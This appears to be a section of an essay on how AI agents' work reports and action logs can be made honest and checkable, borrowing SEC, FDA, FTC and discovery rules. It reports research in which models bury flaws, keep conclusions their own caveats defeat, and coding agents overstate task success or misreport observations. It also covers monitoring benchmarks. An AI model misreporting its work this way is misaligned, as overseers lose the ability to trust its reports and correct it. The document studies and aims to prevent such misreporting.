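Here a company has to compare its material facts with each other, which no checker can do by looking at type sizes. The guidance lists no violations and creates no new legal requirements. Under the guidance, leaving a material item out of an overview should not automatically trigger the buried facts doctrine, because an overview can't disclose everything. Similarly, an agent could reasonably state only in the body of its report which format rule each of the 312 records broke.

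That protection would not help much with the loss itself. The Commission expects an overview to be balanced and to cover opportunities as well as the problems that most concern executives. An opening that announces success and leaves the missing customers for later is not balanced, even if every statement in it is true.

### The first half page of a drug label

Drug labels had the same problem with length. In the Federal Register (2006), the FDA observed that labels had become longer and more complex, which made it harder for health care practitioners to find the most critical information. It responded by requiring a section called Highlights at the top of the label. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, reported that the section would be about half a page long.

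The current rules, in the eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* products, put Highlights first and set the order of the headings within it. Each reference in Highlights to the full label must include the number of the section with the details. The rules apply to new drugs and those approved since mid-2001, but older drugs may keep an older format.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires Highlights to open with a fixed statement that it does not contain everything needed to use the drug safely. Some drugs carry a boxed warning, which the FDA can require for risks of death or serious injury. Highlights must summarize that warning in no more than 20 lines of bold type, inside a box, under a capitalized heading that contains the word "WARNING". The entry for other warnings holds only the most clinically significant information, including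 anything that would affect a decision to prescribe the drug. A serious side effect included there must not be repeated in the list of adverse reactions.

A reviewer can spot some violations by counting or looking, such as a 21-line summary or a reference without a section number. To judge whether the manufacturer picked the right warnings, the reviewer needs medical knowledge and must compare Highlights with the full label. Manufacturers submit proposed labels to the FDA with their applications, so an expert can correct a bad selection before any doctor relies on it. An agent's opening paragraph usually reaches the overseer without such a review, which is a reason to give it requirements that a program can check.

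### A prominence requirement for AI outputs

These rules suggest that answers and final reports should be required to state any fact that undercuts the main conclusion with that conclusion, at least as prominently, and to reword the conclusion if the fact defeats it.

A material fact undercuts a conclusion if it gives the reader a reason to doubt or limit that conclusion. It defeats the conclusion if it shows that the conclusion, as that reader would understand it, is false or unsupported. The 312 missing records defeat "the migration succeeded" if the task was to move every record. If the company had told the agent to discard malformed records, the report could still say "succeeded", with the number beside it. The skipped test suite doesn't show that anything went wrong, so it only undercuts a claim that the migration succeeded, but it defeats a claim that the migration passed its tests.

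The SEC's interpretations also support the last part of the requirement, about wording. The staff object to labels that don't match what a company measured, such as "net revenue" for revenue minus certain expenses. They add that a measure can be so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment won't cure it. By the same reasoning, some conclusions are too misleading for an adjacent sentence to correct.

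A checker could apply the requirement to a final report in three steps:

1. List the material facts in the log that undercut the main conclusion.
2. Find each prominent place where the conclusion appears, such as a title, an opening line or a notification. Check that the facts appear there too, in type that is no smaller or fainter and in words that are no vaguer. "Successfully migrated" beside "some validation issues" fails this step, much as "record performance" beside a bare net loss would.
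3. Read the conclusion by itself. If somebody who saw nothing else would be wrong about whether the work is finished, the agent has to reword it.

The opening of the migration report could then read as follows, if the skipped suite covers invoicing:

> The migration is incomplete because 312 of 40,000 customer records are not in the new database. They failed a format check, and log entry 5,870 lists them. Invoicing is also untested because I skipped its test suite. The other four suites passed. I recommend keeping the old database until you have decided what to do about the missing records and the invoicing tests.

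This takes 68 words of a 1,500-word report. The arithmetic starts from the 40,000 records the company asked for and works down to what the agent delivered. The SEC's staff want companies to present their calculations in the same order. Deloitte's *Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence* explains that a company showing how its own measure relates to the GAAP one should begin with the GAAP figure.

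"Incomplete" is a fair description of a job that is 99.2 percent done, because the word doesn't imply harm. It would be wrong only if the agent had established that all 312 records were duplicates.

### When the caveat leaves the conclusion standing

Models sometimes disclose a fact that defeats their conclusion and then keep the conclusion. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Language Models Are "Insecure" Reporters*. They use "insecure reporting" to mean hiding flaws that undermine an otherwise successful account. They built eight adversarial scenarios to provoke it and tested whether models disclosed more when the prompt ended with "Be honest in your response." The instruction increased disclosure substantially in most of the scenarios. Rocchia (2026) summarizes and partly replicates the study in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*.

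The result was more awkward in a scenario called Hide Pending Tool Call. The model gets the log of an agent that ran one query and then a broader one. The tool accepted the broader query but never returned its results, and the user asks a question that only those results can answer. Suppose the first query counted customer complaints in the north, the second was meant to count them nationwide, and the user asks for the country's most common complaint. The table uses this invented case to illustrate each grade of report, and includes the results Rocchia gives for GPT-5.5.

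| Grade | Example | Ordinary prompt | With "Be honest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | "Late delivery is the most common complaint." | 59% | 2% |
| Caveat | "Late delivery is the most common complaint, though the nationwide query has not returned." | 41% | 98% |
| Flag | "I can't answer yet, because the nationwide query has not returned. In the north it is late delivery." | 0% | 0% |

When asked directly whether data was missing from any tool call's results, GPT-5.5 identified the problem in every log tested. The instruction to be honest changed how often the model mentioned the problem, but never changed the conclusion.

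How effective the instruction appears depends on which outcome an evaluator measures. With the instruction, the share of reports that disclosed the missing results in some form rose from 41 to 98 percent, but no report withheld the unsupported answer, with or without it.

A caveat can satisfy a duty to disclose because that duty requires only that the fact be present. The example in the table states the fact plainly, in the same sentence as the answer, but it fails the prominence requirement because the main clause makes a claim about the whole country from data about the north. The company's president in *Blanchette* made a similar mistake when he sent shareholders the correct position without telling them to disregard the prospectus. The user likewise has an answer and a fact that removes the basis for it, and must work out that the fact overrides the answer.

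SEC staff guidance covers nearly the same situation in forecasts. A company that forecasts its own measure can sometimes leave out the numerical comparison with GAAP. It must then disclose that it is relying on an exception, identify the unavailable information and give its probable significance, all at least as prominently as the forecast. The caveat in the table identifies the missing information but leaves out its significance, which is that the most common complaint nationwide may be something else.

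The grades are a limited measure of prominence because they record whether the conclusion changed, not where the caveat was. The 98 percent would include a caveat whether it was in bold in the first line or at the very end. Getting a model to mention a problem in a caveat rather than omit it also helps somewhat, since a careful reader of a short answer will often see the problem.

A caveat is sometimes the right grade, too. If 95 percent of the company's customers lived in the north, "probably late delivery, but the nationwide query has not returned" would be a sensible answer. An evaluator who rewarded only flags might teach models to refuse whenever any data was missing. The prominence requirement only requires models to limit the claim to what the data supports, and adding "probably" or "in the north" can be enough.

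That difference is hard to grade automatically. Rocchia found a similar shift from omissions to caveats in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but when he rechecked 15 reports that an AI judge had graded as flags, he agreed with only 11 of the grades. An evaluator who relies on an AI judge should therefore have people check the reports near the line between a caveat and a flag.

### Google's health disclaimer

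Prominence depends on how a statement is displayed as well as how it is worded. In 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google gave no disclaimer when it first showed users medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner, which carried the Guardian's report, users had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the additional advice to find the disclaimer, which was in a smaller, lighter font. It told users to see a professional for a diagnosis or medical advice, and warned that the AI's responses could contain mistakes.

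Google did not dispute that the disclaimer was missing from the first view, or that its type was smaller and lighter. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice. Besides the disclaimer, the spokesperson said, the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate".

This would be an easy case under the SEC staff's criteria. The advice came first, in larger and darker type than the disclaimer, which appeared only after a click. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher quoted in the report, thought a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from clicking further. That is plausible, though the report doesn't measure how many users opened the full text or noticed the disclaimer when they did.

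Google's reply is partly convincing, because a summary of chest pain symptoms that tells the reader when to call an ambulance helps her more than a general notice. The same kind of disclaimer also appeared below the advice whether the advice was right or wrong, so moving it to the top at full size, as one patient advocate wanted, would remind readers that summaries can contain mistakes without helping them tell which ones do. In its 2003 guidance, the SEC warned companies that boilerplate disclaimers are generally unhelpful and detract from an overview. A better disclosure would be specific to the answer. If the sources behind a summary disagreed about a dose, for example, the prominence requirement would mean stating the disagreement beside the dose.

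In this case, the button and the font were part of Google's page, so an evaluator who reads only a model's text could pass an answer for containing a disclaimer that few users will see. The test should use the screen as it appears before anyone clicks. Likewise, if the software that runs the migration agent shows the overseer a one-line notification and collapses the rest of the report, the 312 records have to be mentioned in that line.

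### If everything is prominent

A rule that rewards putting facts at the top may lead agents to put all of them there. A warning about the missing customers could then be lost among trivial ones, which is the danger the Supreme Court saw in *TSC*. Regulators worry about this with companies too. According to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), the SEC is asking for comments on reforming Regulation S-K and is most interested in concrete ways to reduce immaterial disclosures.

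The requirement covers few facts, because it applies only to those that undercut the main conclusion. A fact doesn't have to be prominent just because it is material. The agent's choice of a slower transfer method might matter to next month's budget, but it doesn't undercut the claim that the records were moved, so it can go further down.

For the facts that remain, the FDA's length limit is a useful model. Because Highlights has only about half a page, a manufacturer can't protect itself by listing every risk there. It has to choose which risks to include, and the section numbers let a doctor find the others. A company could similarly cap the opening of an agent's report at 100 words and require the agent to include the number of other problems and where to find them.

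A cap keeps some facts from appearing at the top, but agents' reports are already highly selective. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with the record of what they did, and found that the accounts mentioned about one action in eleven, regardless of how the session went. At that rate, a report on 6,000 actions would mention about 545. Since agents already choose which facts to include, it is better to give them a rule for choosing.

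An agent could still abuse the cap by filling its 100 words with small problems and leaving the worst for the body. The FDA's line counts wouldn't catch this, so an evaluator also needs to test how the agent ranks problems. She could show people who oversee such work one problem from the opening and one from the body, and ask which they would rather know about before accepting the work. If they usually choose the one from the body, the agent has ranked its problems badly.

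Sometimes even the serious problems won't all fit. Suppose the agent had lost records from 30 tables, each for a different reason. Then the change in wording matters most, because an overseer who reads "the migration failed: 30 tables are missing records" knows not to accept the job. She can learn the 30 reasons afterwards.

An agent can also make room by claiming less. Few facts undercut "39,688 of 40,000 records transferred", but any fault in the log undercuts "the migration was a complete success". This incentive is mostly healthy, but an agent that takes it too far will write openings like "I ran the migration script", which no missing record contradicts but which is useless to the overseer. The request therefore has to set a minimum for what the opening covers. The company asked for 40,000 records in the new database, so the opening has to say whether they are there.

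## Proximity: keeping a qualification next to the claim it limits

A report's opening has room for the main conclusion and the few facts that undercut it. The rest of the 1,500-word migration report contains dozens of smaller claims about backups, tests and running times. Many of them need a qualification, which is a statement that limits what a claim means. The agent can put each qualification next to its claim, as American regulators tell advertisers to do.

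### The FTC's rule for advertisements

The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), a staff guide to online advertising, tells advertisers to place a disclosure as close as possible to the "triggering claim", the one that makes the disclosure necessary. The 2000 version used the looser wording "near, and when possible, on the same screen". Where practical, the staff prefer to include the limit in the claim itself, so a jeweller who sells imitation pearls should write "imitation" directly before "pearl".

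According to the guide, people don't read every word on a page, so they are more likely to see a disclosure that is next to something they are already reading. They are also more likely to connect the two. Someone who scrolls through a lot of unrelated text before reaching the disclosure may not relate it to a claim she read earlier. One of the guide's mock advertisements puts the price of a home security camera in one column and the monthly service fee in another. A buyer who zooms in on the price on her phone may never see the fee.

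Shareholders in *National Home Products* had the same difficulty because the facts were scattered. The FTC's rule is easier to check than the judge's test in that case because it applies to a single claim and depends on how far away the qualification is.

Linking to a qualification is seldom an adequate substitute for putting it next to the claim. Advertisers may use a link for details, but not for anything integral to the claim. In the guide's example, a seller promotes a cooler for keeping food cold on road trips, but the cooler may let bacteria grow when the temperature is above 80°F. A link labelled "Important Health Information" is not enough, and the warning belongs next to the claim. The camera seller may write "Service plan required" beside the price and link to a complicated list of monthly rates, as long as buyers see the full cost before they pay. Buyers can already see on the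 page that there is a fee. Links that just say "details" or "more information" are likely to be inadequate because they give readers no reason to click.

Even an adjacent disclosure can't cure a false claim. If it contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim.

The guide is not binding law, and following it does not protect a company from liability. FTC staff ultimately judge a disclosure by whether consumers actually get the information. When it requested comments on revising the guide, the FTC (2022) complained that companies were wrongly citing it to justify misleading practices. Some had claimed they could avoid liability by putting required disclosures behind links, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Modernizing Its Digital Deception Guidance*. The FTC does not appear to have published a revised guide since.

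### How distance adds up

Suppose an overseer reads a share *q* of a report's paragraphs, chosen at random. If a claim and its qualification are in different paragraphs, she has to be lucky twice:

Chance of seeing both, apart = *q* × *q* = *q*²

If they are in the same paragraph, she has to be lucky only once:

Chance of seeing both, together = *q*

An overseer who reads a fifth of the report (*q* = 0.2) has a 20 percent chance of seeing both a claim and its qualification if they are together, and a 4 percent chance if they are apart. If three facts are scattered, the chance of seeing all of them is 0.8 percent.

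The chance that she reads the claim but misses its qualification matters more, because she would then come away with a false belief. That chance is *q*(1 − *q*) when the two are in separate paragraphs and zero when they share one.

| Share read (*q*) | Sees both, together | Sees both, apart | Sees only the claim, apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 16% |
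| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is highest for someone who reads half the report, because she reads enough to come across many claims but not enough to find their qualifications. In this model, the distance between a claim and its qualification has no effect on someone who reads everything. This may help explain why a court that reads prospectuses cover to cover is fairly tolerant of that distance.

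Some of the calculation's assumptions are plainly wrong. One is that every paragraph is equally likely to be read, when most people start at the top. But if every overseer reads the first paragraph, where the claim appears, and a random fifth of the rest, all of them see a qualification next to the claim and 20 percent see a distant one, so the ratio is still five to one.

The model also assumes that reading one paragraph doesn't affect the chance of reading another. Somebody who has just read a claim will often read on, so they are more likely to see a qualification in the next paragraph than one three pages later. Some readers also read more than others. If half of them read 40 percent of the report and half read none of it, the average is still 20 percent, but 8 percent see both facts when they are apart. A suspicious overseer may also search for the qualification.

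Most of these corrections reduce the estimated harm from placing a qualification far from its claim. One increases it, because in the model everyone who sees both facts connects them, which the FTC's staff doubt. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration.

Repeating a qualification far from the claim it limits is less effective than stating it once beside the claim. If an overseer reads the paragraph containing the claim and a fifth of the other paragraphs, and the qualification appears in five of those others, the probability that she sees it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. She is certain to see a single copy placed in the same paragraph as the claim.

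### Two requirements, and the skipped test suite

The first requirement is that a qualification must be in the same sentence as its claim or, if it doesn't fit there, in the same paragraph. Suppose the testing section of the migration report reads "the test suites passed", and a list of notes two pages later includes the fact that the agent did not run the invoicing suite. This report fails the requirement, but it would comply if the testing section read "Four of the five test suites passed, but I did not run the fifth, which covers invoicing." If the agent repeats the claim in a closing summary, it must repeat the qualification too, because some overseers will read only the summary. Under the FTC's guide, advertisers should likewise repeat a disclosure, as needed, when they repeat the claim.

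Because a suite was skipped, the agent has to reword its claim that "all tests pass". Moving the note about the skipped suite closer to that claim would not make it accurate.

The second requirement is that each claim about an outcome must include a pointer to the action that verified it. In the migration, the agent could write that four suites passed and point to the four log entries with their results. To claim that all five passed, it would need a fifth entry, which doesn't exist. A simple program could catch the false claim by counting the pointers and opening each one.

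The pointer has to lead to a check of the work. To support a claim that 39,688 records are in the new database, the agent should point to a query that counted them there. A log entry showing that it started the migration script proves only that it tried to move them. The pointer can lead to the results of 900 individual tests, much as the camera seller's link leads to a list of rates, but the overseer should not have to follow it to learn that the agent skipped a test suite.

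### Claims that go beyond the recorded work

Coding agents often make claims that would fail the second requirement. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents from public code repositories. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it. In a sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

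That figure describes the sample, not coding agents in general. The developers had opted into logging their sessions and worked in public. The annotators could not always tell from the records whether a claim was faithful, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers separately collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four patterns. The percentages total more than 100 because some claims showed more than one pattern.

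| Pattern | Share of claims | An agent's claim | What its records supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A code check came back "All clean" | The check had run, but its filtered output gave no such verdict |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new fix was "deployed and healthy" | An older version had passed the health check |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done" | The agent had passed 225 tests and pushed the work to the wrong repository |
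| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A particular audio function was the cause of the silence | The agent had not isolated the cause |

Cases that users noticed and agents admitted may not be typical, so these shares could differ among errors that nobody challenged.

In most of these examples, the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work showed. In another case, an agent tested a software plugin by starting it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would really use it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the result with the mock client and added that startup in the real program still had to be checked, which would have met both requirements in two short sentences.

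A pointer would expose some of these errors more readily than others. An overseer who follows a pointer from "deployed and healthy" to the health check can see that it refers to an older version. But in one case an agent updated a form and the server code, passed a build and reported that "all changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still worked the old way. A pointer to the successful build would have been accurate but would not have revealed this. Similar claims of completeness form the largest subgroup in the study, 110 of the 339 claims. The pointer therefore needs a few words on what the check covered. Yang and colleagues propose that a completion claim should include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything left unverified. They have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

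The researchers tested whether a program can find unfaithful claims. Their detector runs on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and compares each claim with the records that preceded the report. For the baseline, they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the detector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, against 60 percent for the baseline. Of the claims it flagged, 91 percent were unfaithful, against 79 percent for the baseline. Its macro-F1, which averages an accuracy score for unfaithful claims with one for faithful claims, was 93 percent, against 80 percent. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores.

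One of the detector's false alarms shows how the second requirement can be applied too strictly. An agent had reported that installing some packages generated a particular file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted this evidence because the installer normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. If evaluators demanded a separate check for every routine effect, reports would fill with pointers that no overseer needs. For such claims, a pointer to the successful command should be enough.

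A pointer adds a few words, and the errors it could prevent take time to sort out. In the challenged cases, dealing with the problem took a median of three further user turns (mean 4.3) and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity (mean nearly 13). These times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

### Evidence on placement

The study of work reports supports the pointer requirement but did not examine where agents put their qualifications. Two experiments on disclosure are more relevant to that question.

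In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults view the same five health conversations with a chatbot. A baseline group of 116 saw only the generic disclaimer at the bottom of the chat. The other 384 first worked through cards that described specific risks of language models, with examples. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some participants also got an explanation of how the models work. Participants who saw cards trusted the models less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale against 3.13 for the baseline group. Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones. Participants who saw cards were no more confident overall about when to rely on a model, though those who already knew more about AI seemed to gain some confidence.

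The cards appeared before the conversations, were much longer than the disclaimer and asked participants to respond to each one. Any of these features could explain the difference in trust, so the study did not isolate the effect of placement. The general and health-specific cards appeared in the same position, so comparing them does provide evidence about content. It suggests that a qualification should be specific to the subject, wherever it appears. None of the warnings was attached to a particular doubtful claim in an answer. The researchers also did not measure whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones, and someone who just trusts everything less will reject good advice too.

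In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of which were poor. One group saw only the systems' names. Another could also see each system's accuracy by moving the cursor over it, though a few of the poor systems also had high accuracy figures.

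Participants earned 36.4 more coins per task of ten decisions with the accuracy figure when three of the ten systems were poor. They received 30 coins for each correct decision, so this is about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten. The gain was about 0.8 with six poor systems and too small to distinguish from chance with nine. Participants delegated about as often as before but chose better systems.

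Erlei and colleagues recommend putting such information near decision points rather than in separate documentation. The advice is sensible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Every label appeared at the point of choice, and the researchers varied only how much it disclosed and how many systems were poor. They could have tested the advice by adding a group that had to look up the same figures in a manual.

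The timed-reader test could isolate the effect of placement by giving each group the same sentence about the skipped suite in a different place: beside the claim that the other suites passed, in notes at the end, or behind a link. The evaluator should record separately who remembers the claim and who remembers the qualification. If the share who remember both is well above the product of the two separate shares, the two are not independent, as the *q*² calculation assumes they are, and distance matters less than the calculation predicts. Until someone runs this test, the case for proximity rests on the FTC's judgment and on plausible arithmetic.

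### Keeping the text readable

Qualifications interrupt reading, and a reader tired by an "except" or an "unless" in every sentence may stop early. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of when this matters. Suppose inline qualifications reduce the share of the text that people read from *q* to *r*. They then see a claim together with its qualification with probability *r*, instead of *q*² when the qualification is elsewhere, so the inline version does better as long as *r* is greater than *q*². For someone who would otherwise read a fifth of the report, *r* would have to fall below 4 percent before the inline version did worse. For someone who would otherwise read 90 percent, a fall to 80 percent is enough, since 0.9² is 0.81. This drawback is therefore more serious for diligent readers than for hurried ones. The comparison ignores the other facts that people miss when they read less.

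Writers can avoid much of the clutter by narrowing the claim instead of adding to it. "Four of five test suites passed" is shorter than "The tests passed, although one suite was not run." An answer about a lease can say "You can leave after a year if you give two months' notice", which is easy to read and serves the tenant better than "You can leave after a year" with a list of conditions at the end.

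A qualification needs to be beside a claim only if it changes what a reader would take from the claim. Other details can go behind a clearly labelled pointer. A condition that applies to the whole answer, such as the country whose law it describes, can appear once at the top. The FTC also warns against repeating a disclosure so often that people ignore it or it clutters the advertisement.

Agents might also learn to hedge everything. A scoring rule that only penalizes false claims rewards saying less, as Yang and colleagues point out, and so does a bare rule against half-truths. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only prepared the code. The faithful correction keeps the places it had updated and names the exception, whereas an over-hedged report would say nothing definite about any of them. The researchers propose testing a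 scoring system on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the faithful one should get the best score for reporting.

Some claims have too many exceptions to fit in a paragraph. If fourteen conditions limit a tenant's right to leave, the answer can give the number of conditions, the one most likely to affect her and a link to the rest. If the conversation doesn't include enough about her circumstances to identify that condition, questions about them should come before any statement that she can leave.

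## Organizing and labelling agent action logs

A final report points the overseer to log entries that the agent picked. To answer a question the agent did not anticipate, such as whether it deleted anything from the old database, she has to search 6,000 entries listed chronologically. Litigants who receive the other side's records have much the same problem, and two of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deal with it.

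### Two rules on handing over records

Under Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i), as reprinted in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, a party responding to a request for documents must either produce them as it keeps them "in the usual course of business" or organize and label them to match the categories in the request. The rule's drafters added this requirement in 1980. Their note cites a bar association report that it was apparently not rare for parties to deliberately mix critical documents with others in the hope of obscuring their significance. When one litigant produced about 41,000 pages in a way that satisfied neither option, a federal court told it to redo the production.

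Rule 33(d) applies to interrogatories, the written questions that one side must answer for the other. A party may answer by pointing to its business records, but only if finding the answer in them would be about as much work for either side. It must also specify the records in enough detail for the other side to find them as readily as the answering party could. Justia's *McKie et al v. Sears Protection Co. et al* (2011) quotes the rule in full. According to the drafters' 1980 note, a party that already has a summary containing the answer should hand it over.

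In 1970, the drafters let parties answer interrogatories by pointing to records, to spare them burdensome research. Some parties abused this option by pointing to masses of records, so in 1980 the drafters required parties to specify which ones. CounselStack's *Thomason v. Leiter* reproduces an early decision in which the court explained that the option was not meant to impose "a mass of records" on whoever had asked the question. In a case before the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, the government answered each of the plaintiff's interrogatories partly by referring to a list of "potentially relevant boxes of records" in an archive. The plaintiff called this insufficient and asked the court to make the government organize the documents. An agent that drops 312 customer records and writes "see the log for details" has given the same kind of answer as the government.

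### The order in which a log is kept

These rules can apply to an action log if the overseer's questions are treated as the document requests and interrogatories. The option to organize and label is then easy to apply, but the usual-course option is not.

A business files its records so that its own staff can find them, and it has a reason to keep them in order because its staff would be the first to suffer from a mess. If its clerks file invoices by customer, an opponent who receives the files in a lawsuit can look up a customer too. By then, people have relied on the filing order for years, which is some evidence that an outsider can use it.

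Nobody has tested the order of an action log in this way. The surrounding software adds each tool call as it happens, and no one at the company does their daily work from the log. Engineers do read logs, mostly to trace what happened just before a failure, and chronological order suits that. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which actions she can't undo, if they are in entries 212, 3,040 and 5,991. Yet on a literal reading of Rule 34, a developer could comply by giving her the raw log, because that is how the software keeps it. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a complete log can still be very hard to search.

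Interviews in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) support this argument. The 12 researchers and research engineers interviewed used agents on tasks that sometimes ran for 19 hours or more, and all of them had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Suh and colleagues argue that length is only part of the problem, because a chronological record may not suit the reader's question. Asking the agent afterwards helps people who know what they are looking for, but people often first need to find out what deserves attention.

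Unlike an agent's overseer, lawyers in litigation write their requests before they receive any documents. An overseer who doesn't suspect that the agent deleted a table won't ask about deletions. The log therefore needs headings for a standard set of questions, to which she can add her own.

The log's original order is still worth keeping because it lets an auditor reconstruct events and notice gaps. The developer can leave the log as it is and add an index.

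### The equal-burden test

Rule 33(d) applies better to agent logs because it depends on how much work each party would have to do to get the answer, rather than on how anyone keeps records. If the work is unequal, the party with easier access has to write the answer itself.

An agent can usually search 6,000 entries in seconds, far faster than a person can, so it should not answer a foreseeable question by referring her to the whole log. It can state that 312 records are missing, or point to entry 5,870, where she can find the list as quickly as the agent could. The drafters' remark about summaries also applies here, so if the migration script produced a table of errors, the agent should hand it over rather than leave her to rebuild it from the log.

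For questions that nobody anticipated, a fairer comparison is with a person who knows the log well. An evaluator could give the same questions to overseers and to the engineers who built the logging software, and compute a burden ratio:

Burden ratio = overseers' median time to a correct answer ÷ engineers' median time to a correct answer

Suppose overseers take 12 minutes to find out which customers are missing, while the engineers take 40 seconds because they know which query to run. The ratio is 18, which is far from "substantially the same". If a labelled heading brings both groups to 40 seconds, the ratio falls to 1. People who give up or answer wrongly should count as having used all the time allowed. Otherwise, a log that only the quickest readers can understand would score well. A ratio of 1 is not enough by itself, because the log might be equally bad for everyone.

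The overseer could narrow the gap with a search tool or an AI model of her own. Similarly, the drafters' 2006 note on Rule 33, printed among the notes in Justia's *Rule 34*, says that a party responding with electronic records may have to provide technical support or information about its software to make the burdens equal. A vendor that supplies a good search tool with the log makes access more equal. If the tool is a model, though, the overseer also depends on it to find the right entries.

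### An index for the migration log

The index below uses four headings. The entry numbers and counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Heading | The overseer's question | What the index lists | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action types | What did the agent do, and how often? | 5,100 reads, 840 writes, 60 tests and checks | The logging software, from the name of each tool |
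| Irreversible steps | What can't I undo? | Entry 2,304: deleted a temporary table | The logging software, from a list of commands that the company maintains |
| Failed checks | What went wrong? | Entry 5,870: 312 records failed the format check | The logging software, from the tools' results |
| Departures from instructions | Where did the agent not do what I asked? | Entry 5,870: 312 records not transferred. Invoicing test suite: no entry | A person or a model that compares the log with the instructions |

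The software should give each log entry a number when it writes the entry and never reuse or change that number, even if somebody later filters or shortens the log. Otherwise the pointers in the final report will lead to the wrong entries.

The action type is the easiest heading to fill in, but the least informative. If the agent moves everything with one script, the log may contain a single entry labelled "ran script", whether the script copied 40,000 records or erased them. The company can avoid this by requiring the agent to use tools that log each change, or by filling in the index from the database's own record of changes.

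The heading for irreversible steps will include harmless ones, such as deleting a temporary table that the agent made and nobody needs. The index could list every irreversible change to something that existed before the agent started or that reached someone outside, such as an email to a customer, and give only a count of the rest.

A program can't find the skipped test suite by sorting log entries, because the agent never ran the suite and so it has no entry. Someone has to check the log for each of the five suites named in the instructions. Other kinds of departures need more judgment. For example, the sample size of 20 in Suh and colleagues' interviews was a number in the experiment's design, and a program that labels tool calls would have recorded only that the agent wrote a file.

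An index can also hide material events. An overseer who trusts it will seldom read entries it leaves out, so omitting an entry from the index may do more harm than losing the same entry in a raw log. An evaluator can test for omissions by planting 20 material events in a log and counting how many the index lists under the right heading. She should also count how many entries the index lists in total, since an index of all 6,000 log entries would omit nothing but wouldn't help the overseer find the material ones.

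### People who read organized logs

Suh and colleagues built a workspace, also called Atlas, that shows an agent's run as a branching tree of the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. To compare it with an ordinary chat window and file viewer, they had fourteen researchers each review two runs on topics of their own, one in each display. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers and other research outputs.

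Participants rated Atlas higher than the ordinary chat window for understanding what the agent had decided and why, with a median of 6.0 against 3.8. Both displays contained the same information about abandoned directions, but participants using the chat window often missed it because they had to pick it out of a long narration. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas, with a median of 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale. However, participants knew which display was new, and the researchers did not score whether they identified the agent's decisions correctly. Three participants found it easier to keep their place in the chat window.

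In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight participants answered questions about two agent runs of 19 to 40 minutes. Participants used AgentGUI for one run and, for the other, the standard dashboard of Hermes, the open-source agent that had done the work. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard. One participant who scored 50 percent with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

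The dashboard also organized the same categories of information, so the experiment did not compare an index with a raw log. The gap might be larger against a raw log. Results improved most clearly on questions about how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. AgentGUI has a chart showing how the agent spent its time, whereas dashboard users had to work this out from the times of individual messages. This fits the drafters' view that a party should hand over a summary if it has one.

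Participants received questions and were told where to look for the relevant information, so the experiment measured how quickly people can look something up. An overseer who doesn't know that records are missing has a harder task. Suh and colleagues studied something closer to that task but relied on ratings. Neither study shows that an organized log makes people more likely to discover a problem they weren't looking for.

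### Monitoring models that read organized logs

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of that kind for monitoring models, called AgentMonBench. A model has to find decisions in software work that a user ought to verify. The benchmark has three subsets of 100 examples each.

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a description of a program but left the program unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer specifies.
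- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests don't detect. One example replaces an exact match with a looser comparison, which changes the meaning of a score.
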